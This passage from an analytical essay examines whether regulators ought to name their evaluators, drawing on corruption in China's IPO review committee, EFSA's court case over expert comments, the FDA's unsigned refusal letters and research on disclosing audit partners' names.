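Company executives, intermediaries and underwriters (the firms that sell the shares to investors) told Caixin that a company could in effect buy its approval. An official with a role in the review could ask for 300,000 to 500,000 yuan, roughly $50,000 to $80,000 at the time. Intermediaries charged more than 100,000 yuan to arrange one dinner with an official at an expensive restaurant near the CSRC's headquarters.

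One source estimated that a corrupt official could make about 10 million yuan a year, and that a committee member might review up to fifty companies. At those prices, a member would need 20 to 33 payments to make 10 million yuan, which means taking money in about half of their cases. The source added that some members took nothing, and that the others were selective about whom they took money from because they worried about getting caught.

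Most of these people spoke anonymously, and the committee members Caixin contacted wouldn't discuss the allegations. But the sources came from different sides of the transaction, and their accounts were consistent.

Before 2003, a middleman could sell companies both the reviewers' names and an introduction. Afterwards, anyone could read the names on the website for free, but companies still paid a middleman a large sum for an introduction over dinner because they needed someone whom both sides trusted.

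Companies with good connections also had more than five days to act. All seven reviewers attended a preliminary hearing before the CSRC posted their names, so CSRC staff knew who was on the panel before the public did. Four other people were also worth approaching. An executive counted "eleven key people" who could decide an application's fate, including the seven reviewers, two CSRC employees who examined the file first, and two directors of their department. The work of these other four took much longer than the 45-minute final hearing.

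The CSRC may also have been less open than the 2003 rules suggest. In April 2012 it promised to release the name of every committee member, so it probably had not always done so. Separately, once a company's application was public, some public relations companies, law firms and media organisations searched for problems at the company and demanded money to keep quiet about them.

ChinaFile's account leaves unclear how much harm the payments did. The committee approved about 80% of applications, so a corrupt member could often take money for a vote they would have cast anyway. Guo Li, a law professor at Peking University, was among those who wanted the CSRC to publish voting records. That would have exposed members who regularly approved bad companies, but Dal Bó's work on bribing committees suggests it would also have let companies check that the members they paid had voted for them.

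### Hiring the firm with a seat on the committee

A company could try to gain influence without bribing anyone. Some committee members were partners in accounting firms that also audited companies applying for listing. Once the names were public, any applicant could see which firms had a partner on the committee and hire one of them. ChinaFile reports that accounting and law firms were happy to lend people to the committee because the connection was good for business.

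*Do Political Connections Add Value to Audit Firms?* (Yang, 2013) is an early study of these connections in audits for Chinese IPOs. *Agency conflicts in co-regulation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) found that a company was more likely to pass the committee's review if its audit firm had a partner on the committee. It also found that these audit firms weighed what they could gain against the legal and reputational risks when choosing clients.

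A higher pass rate doesn't prove favouritism, because a firm whose partner sits on the committee may know what the committee wants and prepare its clients better, or it may attract better companies. Hau, Zheng and Geng (2024), in *China's IPO Screening with Partial Regulatory Capture*, help distinguish these explanations by tracking the companies after listing. Firms with a seat on the committee attracted more borderline clients, which only just met the listing requirements, and raised those clients' chances of approval. Over the two years after listing, the shares of these companies underperformed those of regular IPOs by 45%. The companies were also less profitable.

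If the connected firms had been picking or preparing better companies, the shares should not have done so badly. These firms were not generally careless either, since Hau and colleagues found that they audited companies that were already listed in much the same way as other firms did. The most likely explanation is that the committee approved some companies it would otherwise have rejected, and investors lost money as a result.

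None of this shows that publishing the names made matters worse. A well-connected accountant could have told clients privately about a seat on the secret committee. Once the names were public, outsiders could notice the pattern by matching audit firms to committee seats.

A later disclosure policy seems to have weakened the advantage of accounting firms connected to the committee. Zhang, Wang and Zhou (2024), in *Examination disclosure, issuance examination committee connections and accountants' IPO market share*, followed accounting firms that worked on IPOs from 2011 to 2021. During that period the CSRC introduced what they call an "issuance examination disclosure policy". Connected firms then lost market share, and those with weaker reputations lost more.

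Judging by its name, this policy disclosed something about how applications were examined. The finding suggests that companies saw less point in hiring a connected auditor once outsiders could follow more of the review, particularly if the auditor had few other strengths. The policy can't have been the original publication of the members' names, which happened more than seven years before the study's data begin, so the finding isn't evidence of what happens when an agency names its evaluators.

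Even this conclusion is uncertain, because the government was also prosecuting securities officials during those years. A company might have avoided a connected firm for fear of an investigation, regardless of what the CSRC disclosed.

### Whom the investigators caught

Some of the officials who got into trouble had been publicly named as committee members. Feng Xiaoshu was a member from December 2004 to April 2007. He bought shares in a company before its IPO through accounts belonging to his mother-in-law and sister-in-law, and made 248 million yuan. In 2017 the CSRC fined him 499 million yuan and banned him from the securities market for life, according to Xie's *Chinese regulator fined half a billion yuan for trading shares*. The public list of members included Feng, but not the relatives whose accounts he used.

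Guo Xudong sat on the committee in 2008 and 2009 and was also a deputy head of the CSRC department that supervised share issues. In March 2026 China's anti-corruption agency accused her of favoring some applicants, accepting stakes in companies and, after she left, taking jobs with businesses she had regulated. *Chinese securities regulators targeted for graft as China woos global capital* (Woo and Zhang, 2026) describes her case and several similar ones. Yang Xiong, an accountant who had served on the committee with her, became unreachable around the end of October 2025. Caixin's *Veteran Accountant Missing as Probe Into Ex-CSRC Official Expands* (2025) linked his disappearance to the investigation into Guo.

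Many of the other cases involved the CSRC's permanent staff and its leaders. Yao Gang, a vice chairman known as the "king of IPOs", took more than 69 million yuan through relatives between 2006 and 2015. A court sentenced him to 18 years in prison, according to Caixin's *Quick Take* (2018). Reuters reported that Tong Daochi, deputy head of the share-issue department in 2006 and 2007, took bribes worth 274 million yuan over a career that included other posts, and received a suspended death sentence. These men's names had never been secret, so hiding or publishing the committee members' names would have made no difference to them.

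Li Zhiling ran the division that reviewed listed companies' plans to raise more money. Sources told Caixin that investigators had found a huge sum in bribes in her ex-husband's bank account (*Court Condemns Ex-Securities Regulatory Official to Life in Prison*, 2017). Bankers who dealt with her found her intimidating, and people who knew her said she rarely socialised and usually went straight home after work, so a rule against dining with applicants would not have caught her.

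Several of the later cases involve shares. A stake in a private company can become far more valuable if the company lists, so an official who holds one has a reason to want the approval. The company doesn't need to see how anyone voted or promise a payment later. Yang Jiaohong, a former IPO official, is accused of buying shares in companies just before they listed. Investigators seized between 200 and 300 million yuan in cash from his home in late 2024, according to Caixin's *Ex-IPO Regulator Found With Up to 300 Million Yuan in Cash* (2025). Wu Guofang, another former official, took bribes disguised as investments in companies that were planning to list.

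This list doesn't show that publicity made corruption worse. The secret committee lasted four years, while its named successors lasted almost twenty and handled a larger market during a long national campaign against corruption. There may be more cases from the later period because investigators looked harder. Some bribery from the secret years came to light later. Liu Wei, an official at another government agency, took a Rolex watch and 50,000 yuan in cash between 2000 and 2002 to help a gas company get listed, and SHINE's *Corrupt forex official jailed for 11 years* reported his sentence years afterwards. Nobody knows how many bribes from either period remain undiscovered, so the two rates of bribery can't be compared.

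The cases do show that naming reviewers wasn't enough to keep them, or the people around them, honest. The CSRC also came to worry about how long reviewers stayed in place. Its revised rules for the committee (China Securities Regulatory Commission, 2017) set the membership at 66, kept the names public, limited members to two years in a row and required at least half of them to change every year. *Polluted IPOs*, a study of how air pollution affects the reviews, reports that the CSRC also continued to draw panels by lottery, a practice that had once supported the secrecy.

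By 2023 China had moved its whole stock market to a system in which the exchanges review listing applications and the CSRC registers them, but the prosecutions continued. In September 2026 a court sentenced Wang Jianjun, a vice chairman of the CSRC until the previous year, to life in prison for taking more than 93 million yuan in bribes, as Caixin's *Former China Securities Regulator Sentenced to Life for $14 Million Graft* (2026) reported.

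Wang Huimin had been in charge of fighting corruption inside the CSRC. Caixin's *China Expels Former Anti-Graft Chief at Securities Watchdog for Bribery* (2025) reports that he was accused of, among other things, taking bribes to help companies list. Prosecutors indicted him in April 2026, according to Caixin's *China Indicts Former Anti-Graft Chief at Securities Watchdog for Bribery* (2026). In July 2016, Wang had attended a ceremony at which two businesses connected with a pending deal donated 26 million yuan to a village that the CSRC was helping out of poverty. Within days, a CSRC committee approved the deal, which put a drug company on the stock market by merging it into a listed one. The timing alone does not prove that the donation influenced the decision, but businesses can make this kind of donation without knowing who is on the committee.

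## What happened to reviewers' names when food and drug regulators opened their files?

China's securities regulator published its reviewers' names but not their individual votes. Similarly, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the EU on risks from food and pesticides, named the members of its expert panels but didn't disclose which expert had written which comment. Two campaign groups took EFSA to court, and in 2015 the EU's highest court ruled in their favor, so EFSA had to match names to comments. In the United States, the FDA began to publish far more about why it refuses drugs, but removed the names of the officials who signed the refusals.

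### EFSA's privacy argument

A company applying for EU approval of a pesticide must submit the published scientific literature on the pesticide's side effects. In 2009 EFSA began to write guidance on how companies should do this. A working group wrote a draft, then revised it in response to comments from outside experts on two EFSA committees.

According to GMWatch's *EU institutions must reveal names of experts*, a scientist hired by EFSA recommended a complete review of the literature, but unnamed panel members replaced this with the Klimisch criterion, a way of scoring how reliable a study is. The change angered campaigners, who thought it would keep independent studies out of pesticide assessments and wanted to know who was responsible.

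In November 2010 the environmental law group ClientEarth and Pesticide Action Network (PAN) Europe asked for the experts' comments and the name of each author. EFSA refused to release the comments, saying that it had to protect its decision-making. The groups sued in April 2011. That December, while the case was under way, EFSA released the comments but blacked out the names, now citing data protection law and the experts' privacy.

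The experts' names, biographies and declarations of interests were already on EFSA's website, so EFSA was defending the confidentiality of votes. Dal Bó's work suggests that such secrecy can make bribery harder, but EFSA cited privacy, not the risk of bribery. The campaigners were worried about experts who already had ties to industry, and a company does not need to bribe someone who agrees with it.

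EFSA won the first round. In *ClientEarth and Pesticide Action Network Europe v European Food Safety Authority* (2013), the EU's General Court held that the link between an expert and a comment was personal data, even though the expert had made the comment at work. EU bodies could then release personal data only to someone who showed that they needed it. The groups argued that many people suspected EFSA of bias, and cited a PAN Europe study that had found that 8 of the 13 members of one EFSA working group had links to industry lobbies. The judges were not persuaded, because the groups already had the experts' names and declarations of interests and had not challenged the independence of any of them.

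The EU's data protection supervisor supported EFSA on appeal. In its pleading, the EDPS (2015) told the judges that scientific experts are not public figures in the way members of parliament are, and that their independence "should be preserved". It objected that the groups hadn't explained why they needed to know who wrote which comment, given everything else they had received, but it did not argue that the experts' names had to stay secret in every case.

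### How the Court of Justice treated the risk to the experts

The Court of Justice overturned the decision in *ClientEarth and PAN Europe v EFSA* (2015). It agreed that the information was personal data, and applied a two-step test. The requester must first show that they need the data. If they do, the public body must consider whether there is any reason to think that disclosure might harm the legitimate interests of the people named. It must release the data if there is no such reason, and otherwise weigh the competing interests.

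The Court of Justice found that the groups had shown a need for the names. It rejected their broadest argument, because a general wish for transparency does not automatically outweigh data protection. But it accepted their evidence of a climate of suspicion around EFSA, which they had supported with the study of industry links. A list of panel members doesn't show how any one of them influenced the guidance. The court therefore disagreed with the General Court, which had faulted the groups for not challenging a particular expert, because they could hardly do so before they knew who had written what.

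EFSA said that disclosure could harm the experts, and gave examples of personal attacks on people who had worked for it. It had taken these examples from documents that the campaign groups themselves had submitted as evidence of experts' links to industry. The court found that the examples did not prove that releasing these names would endanger anyone's privacy or integrity. EFSA had to show a "specific and actual" risk, but had offered only a general one. If that were enough, any EU body that consulted experts on a rule for industry could keep their opinions anonymous. The court added that disclosure might even help the experts, by dispelling suspicion about their links to industry or giving them a chance to answer it.

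The court decided only that EFSA had no evidence of harm in this case, not that naming experts is harmless. An agency that could document threats against a particular scientist would get to the weighing stage and might win there. The campaigners also had more evidence than many people who ask for names would have. Someone who distrusts an agency but has no study or similar evidence might still fail at the first step.

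Pecsteen, in *Public access to documents*, also reads the judgment as requiring concrete evidence of risk, and thinks that even the appearance of a conflict of interest can help to justify disclosure. She compares it with another case from the same month, about a request for the names of all members of the European Parliament who belonged to an extra pension scheme. The judges granted access only to the names of those who had also voted on the scheme. An agency can likewise name the experts who shaped a disputed decision without naming everyone it has consulted.

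### What EFSA released and what it kept back

EFSA sent the campaigners the documents on 28 October 2015, almost five years after their request. The documents showed which panel and working group members had made which changes, according to NutraIngredients' *EFSA hands over names attached to expert comments*. By then, the guidance had been in place for more than four and a half years. This resembled delayed disclosure, except that nobody had told the experts in advance that their names would be released.

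EFSA still withheld the names of its own staff, saying that they had different duties from outside experts, were already subject to internal and external checks, and were not covered by the judgment. It identified comments from national representatives on its Pesticide Steering Committee by country but not by name, on the grounds that the representatives had spoken for their governments. That is a fairly narrow reading of the judgment, because the case concerned outside experts on two bodies, including the steering committee, and the court had annulled EFSA's refusal without distinguishing between the two bodies. PAN Europe said it was "happy for now" but had asked its lawyers about a further challenge.

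Staff can influence guidance as much as outside experts can, and perhaps more, since staff often write the text. The argument about national representatives is stronger, because the public can question a government that is answerable for a comment. But this does not reveal whether the official who wrote the comment had ties to a pesticide company.

EFSA also warned that the ruling could make scientists less willing to speak freely. Its director, Bernhard Url, said science needs a protected room in which people can challenge each other. The case provides no evidence for or against this warning, because these experts wrote their comments before anyone knew their names would be released. Testing it would mean studying the people who joined EFSA's panels after 2015.

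### How the FDA stopped keeping separate opinions

EFSA had a record of who wrote each comment, so the Court of Justice could rule on that information. At the FDA, a 2019 change of procedure meant that in some cases no comparable record existed.

When the FDA approves a drug, it publishes the documents from its review. Traditionally, each group of specialists, such as doctors, statisticians or pharmacologists, wrote its own review. In *Integrated Drug Reviews at the US Food and Drug Administration* (2020), Herder, Morten and Doshi explain that Congress required publication in 2007, after regulatory failures over drugs such as the painkiller Vioxx. The law treats a scientific review as the work of the reviewer and forbids managers to alter it once it is final. Readers could therefore see that a statistician had opposed a drug that the agency later approved.

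In June 2019 the FDA announced that the specialists would write one joint review instead. It said this would make its assessments clearer and explain its approvals better. Herder and colleagues doubted that busy doctors would read the joint reviews either, and warned that researchers would lose a lot of detail, including each reviewer's opinion on whether to approve the drug. Two of these three critics had organised a public comment making these points, which 54 academics and researchers signed.

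The FDA first used the new format for Dovato, an HIV drug. Reviewers wrote no individual reviews of Dovato, so the agency had none to publish. Herder and colleagues call this a "troubling loophole". Congress had required the agency to publish the documents it generated during a review, and assumed that these would include separate opinions.

The FDA's file on the drug Balversa contained a joint review with a list of reviewers. In October 2019 Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, asked the agency for anything those reviewers had written individually that had gone into the joint text. The group made the request under the Freedom of Information Act, the main US law on access to government records. The FDA did not respond, so Public Citizen sued. The agency then said it had no such documents, and the group dropped the case.

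The reviewers' names stayed public in the Balversa file, but readers could no longer tell which reviewer held which opinion. EFSA's readers had the same problem before 2015. The FDA's stated aim was better communication, but a joint review also makes it harder for a company to single out the scientist who objected to its product, and for the public to notice when someone has overruled that scientist. The 2007 law still requires a summary of any disagreements within the review team and how the team resolved them. Readers can no longer compare that summary with the original opinions, so they have to trust the co-authors to record the disagreements fully.

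Herder and colleagues raised the possibility that the FDA wanted to get around its duty to publish individual reviews, but they didn't show that it did. They also thought that a joint review with only one assessment might break the 2007 law. No court had ruled on this when they wrote, and Public Citizen's suit could not settle it because the group had asked only for existing records.

### Refusal letters with and without a signature

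If the FDA finishes reviewing a drug application and can't approve it in its current form, it sends the company a complete response letter. The letter lists the application's problems and often how to fix them. The FDA has long published such letters for drugs it later approved. It generally kept the others secret, because its regulations treat even the existence of an unapproved application as confidential unless it is already public knowledge. The FDA had maintained that it would need to change its regulations before it could publish those letters, according to the consumer group CSPI (2026).

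In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 of these letters, all for drugs it had since approved, under the slogan "radical transparency". Wicks and Butler (2025), in *Radical Transparency or Radical Redundancy*, point out that the vast majority were already public in the agency's approval files. The FDA generally left the officials' names in. BioSpace's *FDA Rejections* could therefore report, for example, that Ellis Unger, then a senior official in the FDA's drug centre, had signed the refusal of a muscular dystrophy drug that the agency approved four months later.

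The bigger change came in September, when the FDA published 89 letters about applications that were still pending or that companies had withdrawn. It also promised to release new letters promptly after sending them. This time, it removed the signer's name from each letter. BioSpace's *FDA Drops Another Cache of Heavily Redacted Rejection Letters* also reported this difference.

When an agency withholds information under the Freedom of Information Act, officials usually mark each deletion with the number of the exemption they are using. The FDA marked the missing names "(b)(4)", the exemption for trade secrets and confidential commercial information. Dickos, Butler and Wicks (2025), in *CRLs Today, (Potential) Lawsuits Tomorrow*, could see no plausible basis for this, because the identity of an FDA official does not belong to the company. They wondered whether the agency had meant (b)(6),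 the exemption for personal privacy. The FDA normally removes names from its records on privacy grounds, according to Morgan Lewis' *FDA’s Evolving Complete Response Letter Disclosure Practices* (2025).

The FDA relied on the commercial exemption, treating its officials' names as if they were companies' secrets. The choice matters because an agency that relies on the privacy exemption has to consider how much disclosure would intrude on the person and whether the public has a good reason to know. The FDA would then have had to explain why a senior official's signature on a government decision is private, when it had published many such signatures before.

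The FDA was still doing this six months later. In a letter of 5 March 2026 about drug application 220140, the FDA (2026) used the same (b)(4) mark to blank out the signatory and the contact for questions. The published copy still shows the time of the signature to the second.

The FDA does not seem to have given a reason for removing the names. In its September announcement, it said it would remove trade secrets, confidential commercial information and "personal private information", but keep company names. It didn't mention signatories. If the FDA regards signatories' names as private information, that would explain why it deleted them, but not the exemption it cited.

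Hiding the name does little to protect an official from the company. The FDA sends the letter to the company and tells it whom to contact with questions, so the company presumably knows who signed it. Investors, patients, journalists and competitors can't find out. Some of them may be very angry about a refusal, and an official could reasonably want to avoid them.

### What the letters revealed about companies' own accounts

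FDA staff had long been unhappy with how companies described rejections. Elizabeth Jungman, a former FDA chief of staff, told an industry conference in June 2026 that it drove people at the agency "crazy" when a press release didn't quite match the rejection letter. BioSpace's *FDA’s radical transparency policy for rejections runs into legal uncertainty* reported her remarks.

In 2015, FDA researchers compared refusal letters, which the public couldn't see, with the companies' press releases. Pharmacy Times (2025) gives the detailed results.

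| What the FDA wrote | Number | How many the companies disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Statements about efficacy | 191 | 30 (16%) |
| Statements about safety | 150 | 22 (15%) |
| Statements of all kinds | 687 | 93 (14%) |
| Letters asking for a new trial on safety or efficacy | 32 | 19 (59%) |
| Letters reporting more deaths among treated patients | 7 | 1 |

Companies disclosed 52 of the FDA's 341 statements about safety and efficacy (15%). They issued no press release for 18% of the letters.

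The FDA cited the 85% figure in July 2025 when it accused companies of often misrepresenting its decisions. The figure measures omissions, which aren't always misleading, since a short press release can summarise a long letter fairly without repeating every point. The last two rows of the table are more troubling, because an investor or a patient would want to know that more people had died on the drug, or that the company needed another trial, which can take years.

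Once the letters were public, anyone could make the same comparison. PharmaVoice reports that what Corcept Therapeutics had told investors about the refusal of its drug for Cushing's syndrome differed from what the FDA had written. Stealth BioTherapeutics had announced a refusal in May 2025 without detailing the FDA's concerns. The letter showed that one of the company's studies had missed its main goals and that the FDA had found problems at the factory.

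The letters' publication reflected well on other companies. Zealand Pharma had already published most of what was in its letter. Replimune's account of why the FDA had refused its melanoma treatment also held up, according to Oncology Pipeline's *Real transparency on FDA rejections*. Readers learned nothing new from Rocket Pharmaceuticals' letter because the FDA had blacked out most of it.

These cases show that publication can expose a misleading account, but they are weaker evidence on whether companies have become more honest, because Stealth, Zealand and Replimune all announced their refusals before September 2025, while they could still expect the letters to stay secret. A fair test would repeat the 2015 comparison for refusals announced since then. Companies now have a stronger reason to be careful. Debevoise's *FDA’s Real-Time Release of Complete Response Letters (“CRLs”)* (2026) warns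 them that shareholders may cite any discrepancy in a lawsuit.

The FDA's version can be incomplete too. Dickos and colleagues note that a refusal letter gives only the agency's side, whereas the company usually also speaks at public meetings of the agency's outside advisers. Capricor Therapeutics, whose cell therapy the FDA had refused, complained that the agency had published its letter without warning and had misinterpreted its data. Dickos and colleagues also wonder whether officials will write less frankly once they know the public will read their letters. Nobody has shown that they do, and leaving out signatures might even encourage frankness. None of the comparisons between letters and press releases depend on knowing who signed the letters.

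### How an unnamed company challenged publication

In April 2026 the law firm Covington & Burling petitioned the FDA on behalf of a drug company it did not name. The company called the FDA's release of rejection letters unlawful and asked the agency to stop. If the FDA continued, the company wanted it to notify a company before publishing its letter, allow ten days for objections, and explain in writing any decision to publish despite an objection, according to BioSpace's *Unnamed pharma files citizen petition targeting FDA’s trove of rejection letters*. The company argued that the FDA had left in clinical details that competitors could use to help get their own drugs approved.

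This was lawful lobbying through an official channel, and the petitioner had a serious legal argument. Jungman, who had left the FDA the year before, also thought that publishing some of these letters was "just not legal" because of the rule about unapproved applications. Still, the public could not learn which company was asking the agency to withhold the letters, and the agency had removed the names of the officials who signed them.

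The FDA stopped posting new letters within days of the petition. It didn't announce this, and the government didn't confirm until July that it had "temporarily paused" the releases in April, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Pauses Real-Time Release of Drug Rejection Letters* (2026). Marty Makary, the commissioner who had championed the policy, had left in May. The FDA said only that it was evaluating the process, so the petition may not have been the only cause of the pause.

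On 10 July, a few days after confirming the pause, the FDA posted 14 more letters, as Fierce Biotech reported. Most dealt with product quality and factories, and only three raised clinical issues. The FDA had redacted some so heavily that whole sections were unreadable.

Meanwhile, the agency was trying to strengthen the policy's legal basis. Makary had asked Congress for explicit authority to release the information in the letters. The FDA also planned a rule to end the presumption that the existence of an application is confidential, and BioCentury's *FDA to shore up legal basis for CRL disclosures* (2026) reported that the proposal was due in October. Dickos told BioSpace that such a rule might not settle how much of each letter the FDA could publish.

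The plan doesn't settle what happens to officials' names either. The FDA said it would continue to redact trade secrets and "personal private information", according to RAPS's *FDA plans rules to rein in drug ads*. Depending on how the agency interprets "personal private information", it could use the rule to justify removing signatures, or it could restore them. By mid-November the releases appeared to be on hold again, Liu (2026) reported in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*.

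### Did publishing the findings cost the public the names?

EFSA's case is the clearest example of this trade. It first withheld the experts' comments altogether. Under pressure from a lawsuit, it then decided to release them with the experts' names removed, and it defended the removal for nearly four more years.

The FDA's refusal letters fit the same pattern, but the evidence is weaker. The agency removed the names from all 89 letters just when it began to publish letters about applications that were still in dispute, so this was unlikely to be one clerk's mistake. But it had not generally published such letters before, so it had no earlier practice of leaving the names in. It may have been more cautious about disputed applications than about drugs it had already approved. Without an official explanation, nobody can be sure that it removed the names because the letters were becoming public.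 The joint reviews are even weaker evidence, since the FDA introduced them twelve years after Congress had made publication compulsory.

When an agency publishes its reasons without names, the public doesn't know whom to question about them. After the FDA refused to approve Replimune's product, some analysts suspected that Vinay Prasad, then the new head of the centre responsible for it, had interfered. The published letter supported the company's account of the scientific objections, but readers couldn't see who had signed it. A signature wouldn't have shown who had influenced the decision behind the scenes, but it would have identified an official whom journalists or Congress could question. The Court of Justice similarly told EFSA that naming the experts might dispel suspicion.

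Names also let outsiders look for patterns across many decisions, as Hau and colleagues did with China's listing committee. Nobody can use unsigned FDA letters to check, for instance, whether officials who later joined drug companies had been unusually lenient.

Even so, an unsigned letter is much better than no letter for a patient who wants to know why the FDA refused a drug. If officials would fight publication harder with their names attached, leaving the names out may be a reasonable concession. Lawmakers who want reviewers' names as well as the documents have to require both. Congress required the FDA to publish its reviewers' work but did not clearly require each reviewer to write a separate opinion, so the FDA could publish one joint document. Legislators who write rules for AI audit reports face the same choice about what to publish and whom to name.

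## Do named evaluators judge better than anonymous ones?

When the FDA took the signatures off its refusal letters, the public lost the chance to question whoever had signed them. Whether evaluators also do worse work when the public can't see their names is a separate question, which researchers have studied in company auditing and scientific peer review. The client already knows the auditor's name before a regulator publishes it, so the audit studies test only whether public accountability improves the work. In the peer-review trials, editors reveal the reviewer's name to the author, who has the most reason to resent a bad verdict, so these trials also show what happens when evaluators lose their protection from the people they judge.

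### A name on a separate form

Companies listed on American stock markets must hire an accounting firm to audit their accounts, and one partner at the firm leads each audit. Until 2017 the firm had to publish only its own name. For audit reports issued from 31 January 2017, Rule 3211 of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of listed companies, also requires the firm to name the partner. The firm does this in a separate document, Form AP, which it usually submits within 35 days after the audit report first appears in an official filing. Anyone can search the forms online, and each partner has an ID number, so readers can follow one person across clients and firms.

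The SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules on Improving the Transparency of Audits* (2016) gives the PCAOB's reasons for naming audit partners. Its inspectors had seen that audits by the same firm varied in quality, but investors couldn't easily find out who had led a particular audit. The PCAOB expected that publishing the names would give partners another reason to protect their reputations. It also hoped that firms would choose partners more carefully, since it had penalised some firms for putting unqualified people in charge.

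The form was a compromise. The PCAOB first suggested in 2009 that partners sign audit reports in their own names, according to *What's in a Name?* (Cunningham, Li and colleagues, 2019). The big accounting firms objected that partners were already accountable to their firms, the regulator and the courts, and that a personal signature would expose them to more lawsuits. Investor groups wanted the signature, and one of them thought a separate form would do less for accountability. Both sides had reason to expect little from the form when the PCAOB settled on it.

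### Why studies of the same rule disagreed

Researchers can't observe the quality of an audit directly, so they look for signs of bad audits in the company's accounts. A common measure uses accruals, the part of reported profit that hasn't yet arrived as cash, such as bills the company expects its customers to pay. Managers have to estimate some of these amounts and can use the estimates to make profit look higher. Unusually large accruals therefore suggest that the auditor accepted estimates it should have challenged.

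*Audit partner identification and characteristics* (Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash, 2019) compared the first year under the rule with the year before. By its measures, audits got better. Fees rose, and companies got their audit reports sooner. *Impact of the disclosure of audit engagement partners on audit quality* (Dao, Xu and Liu, 2019) also linked the rule to smaller abnormal accruals and a higher chance that auditors detect serious weaknesses in a company's internal controls.

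Cunningham and colleagues made the same kind of before-and-after comparison for between 2,203 and 3,226 companies, depending on the measure. They too found smaller accruals, a lower estimated risk of misstated accounts, and higher fees, although wrong opinions on internal controls seemed to become more common. Because audits could have changed in 2017 for reasons unrelated to the rule, they also tested whether audits changed more at the affected companies than at similar companies where the rule made little or no difference. If accruals fell equally in both groups, the rule did not cause the fall.

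The researchers used two main control groups. One consisted of large companies that had already introduced their audit partner at the annual shareholders' meeting and put a recording or transcript online. For the 2016 meetings, they found 167 such companies. The other consisted of companies whose audit reports were signed in the seven months before the rule took effect. Neither group is ideal, because a name somewhere in a recording is harder to find than one in a database, and partners in the second group knew that the public would see their names the following year.

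Against these groups, most of the improvement disappeared, and eight of nine measures of audit quality showed no significant effect. The exception was that companies became quicker to report bad news in their earnings. With nine independent measures and the usual 5% threshold, there is about a 37% chance that at least one will look significant by luck. This effect appeared against both control groups, which makes luck less likely, but accounting researchers disagree about whether the measure works. Fees rose by about 4% compared with companies that had already introduced their partners, but there was no significant rise compared with the other group or with British companies, which served as a third check.

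A study can miss an effect because its sample is too small, so the range of effects consistent with the data also matters. For accruals, the 95% range ran from a fall of 0.019 to a rise of 0.014. An earlier British study had found a fall of 0.041 on a comparable measure. The American rule may have helped a little, but it's unlikely to have helped as much in its first year as the British one seems to have done. Clients with weak internal controls or a high risk of lawsuits, where a partner arguably has the most to fear from publicity, also showed signs of improvement, but not consistently across the measures.

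The first year was also too early for the most direct test, whether a company later has to correct its published accounts, because such corrections, called restatements, come on average more than two years after the start of the period with the error. Cunningham and colleagues couldn't tell whether the rule had little effect because partners were already accountable enough, as the firms had argued, or because a form is weaker than a signature, as the investors had argued.

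### What happened in countries where partners sign

British audit partners have had to sign reports in their own names since 2009. The earlier British study, published by Carcello and Li in 2013, compared the year before the rule with the year after. According to Dao and colleagues' summary of the study, abnormal accruals fell, fewer companies just reached an earnings target, auditors qualified their reports more often, and earnings became more informative to investors. Audit fees also rose.

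Carcello and Li used companies in the United States and elsewhere in Europe as controls, which makes their evidence stronger than a plain before-and-after comparison. However, the rule took effect during the financial crisis, which gave auditors other reasons to be cautious and may not have affected auditors in every country equally.

Blay and colleagues (2014) detected no substantial change in audit quality when the Netherlands introduced a similar signature rule, so signing alone probably doesn't explain the British improvement. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the legal setting matters. British law doesn't allow class-action lawsuits, so British partners may have had less to fear before 2009 than American partners did before 2017, and more room to improve.

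Naming may even have made some judgements worse. Dao and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Cianci and others, in which partners made more aggressive decisions about write-downs under either kind of rule. In accounting, "aggressive" usually means generous to the client.

Lee and Levine (2020), in *Audit partner identification and audit quality*, use a model to show how naming audit partners could backfire. In their model, Form AP makes it more likely that clients can see a partner's past performance. This gives the partner a stronger reason to do good work, but can also give the firm less reason to maintain its own quality controls.

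Suppose a partner misses 10% of serious errors and the firm's internal check catches half of those, so 5% get through. Once the public can see the partner's name, the partner misses only 8%. If the firm then spends less on its check, which now catches only a quarter of the missed errors, 6% get through, so the audits are worse even though the partner is better. Lee and Levine find that the result depends on how closely an outside regulator oversees auditors. The PCAOB inspects American firms, which presumably limits how far they can cut back. A new kind of auditor might not face such an inspector at first.

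### What investors did with the names

Naming audit partners can make them accountable to investors only if investors use the names, and at first they didn't seem to. Doxey and colleagues found no significant market reaction when the PCAOB released the forms naming them, perhaps because a name means little on its own.

Audit partners' names became more useful once investors could connect them with mistakes. In the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Investors Care Who Led the Audit?*, Aobdia, Castellani and Richardson looked at companies that had not restated anything but shared an audit partner with a company that had. In the days around the restatement announcement, these companies' shares did 0.86 percentage points worse than those of other companies affected by the news. The gap was larger after more serious restatements and for small, risky or unprofitable clients. Aobdia advises the PCAOB, which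 has an interest in showing that its rule works, but the finding is plausible because a restatement gives investors specific information about the partner's work.

A reaction like this gives companies a reason to avoid partners with bad records and partners a reason to fear restatements. A partner might respond by auditing more carefully or by resisting a correction after finding an old mistake, and share prices can't show which is more common.

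Two accountants sign each Chinese audit report, but investors used to learn who they were only when the annual report came out. Since 1 March 2020, a company listed in Shanghai or Shenzhen has had to publish the accountants' names and experience when it proposes to appoint an audit firm, before the work begins. It must also name the partner who will check the quality of the audit.

According to *The Value of Ex Ante Auditor Disclosure*, share prices rose significantly on these announcements after the reform, but not on the bare announcements before it. Investors responded most clearly to information they could read directly, such as how many years an accountant had practised. They responded weakly to a history of restatements, which they had to look up, and not at all to signs of manipulated earnings at an accountant's other clients, which they would have had to work out. They responded to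 the lead partner's quality but not to the second accountant's.

China had also just revised its securities law, which made it easier for audit firms to enter the market, so investors may have had a new reason to care who the auditors were. The researchers reply that a general effect of the law would have shown up at all kinds of companies, but the reaction was concentrated at those where information was easy to get. Their study measures what investors expected of the audits, not whether the audits improved. Shareholders also had little influence over the choice of audit firm, since they almost never reject the one proposed.

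### The client always knew

The companies in all these studies knew who was leading their audits. The partner dealt with their managers and, at some American companies, was introduced at the annual meeting. During the debate over the American rule, some people told the PCAOB that the partner's identity was generally not secret and that regulators could easily find it out.

A company could therefore flatter or threaten its audit partner, or take its business elsewhere, just as easily before the rule as after it. Form AP changed only what the public knew. If audits barely improved, public naming added little to the accountability partners already faced from their firms, the PCAOB and the courts. The studies can't show whether a partner whose name was hidden from the client would have been tougher, because clients always knew who their partners were.

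### When the author learns the reviewer's name

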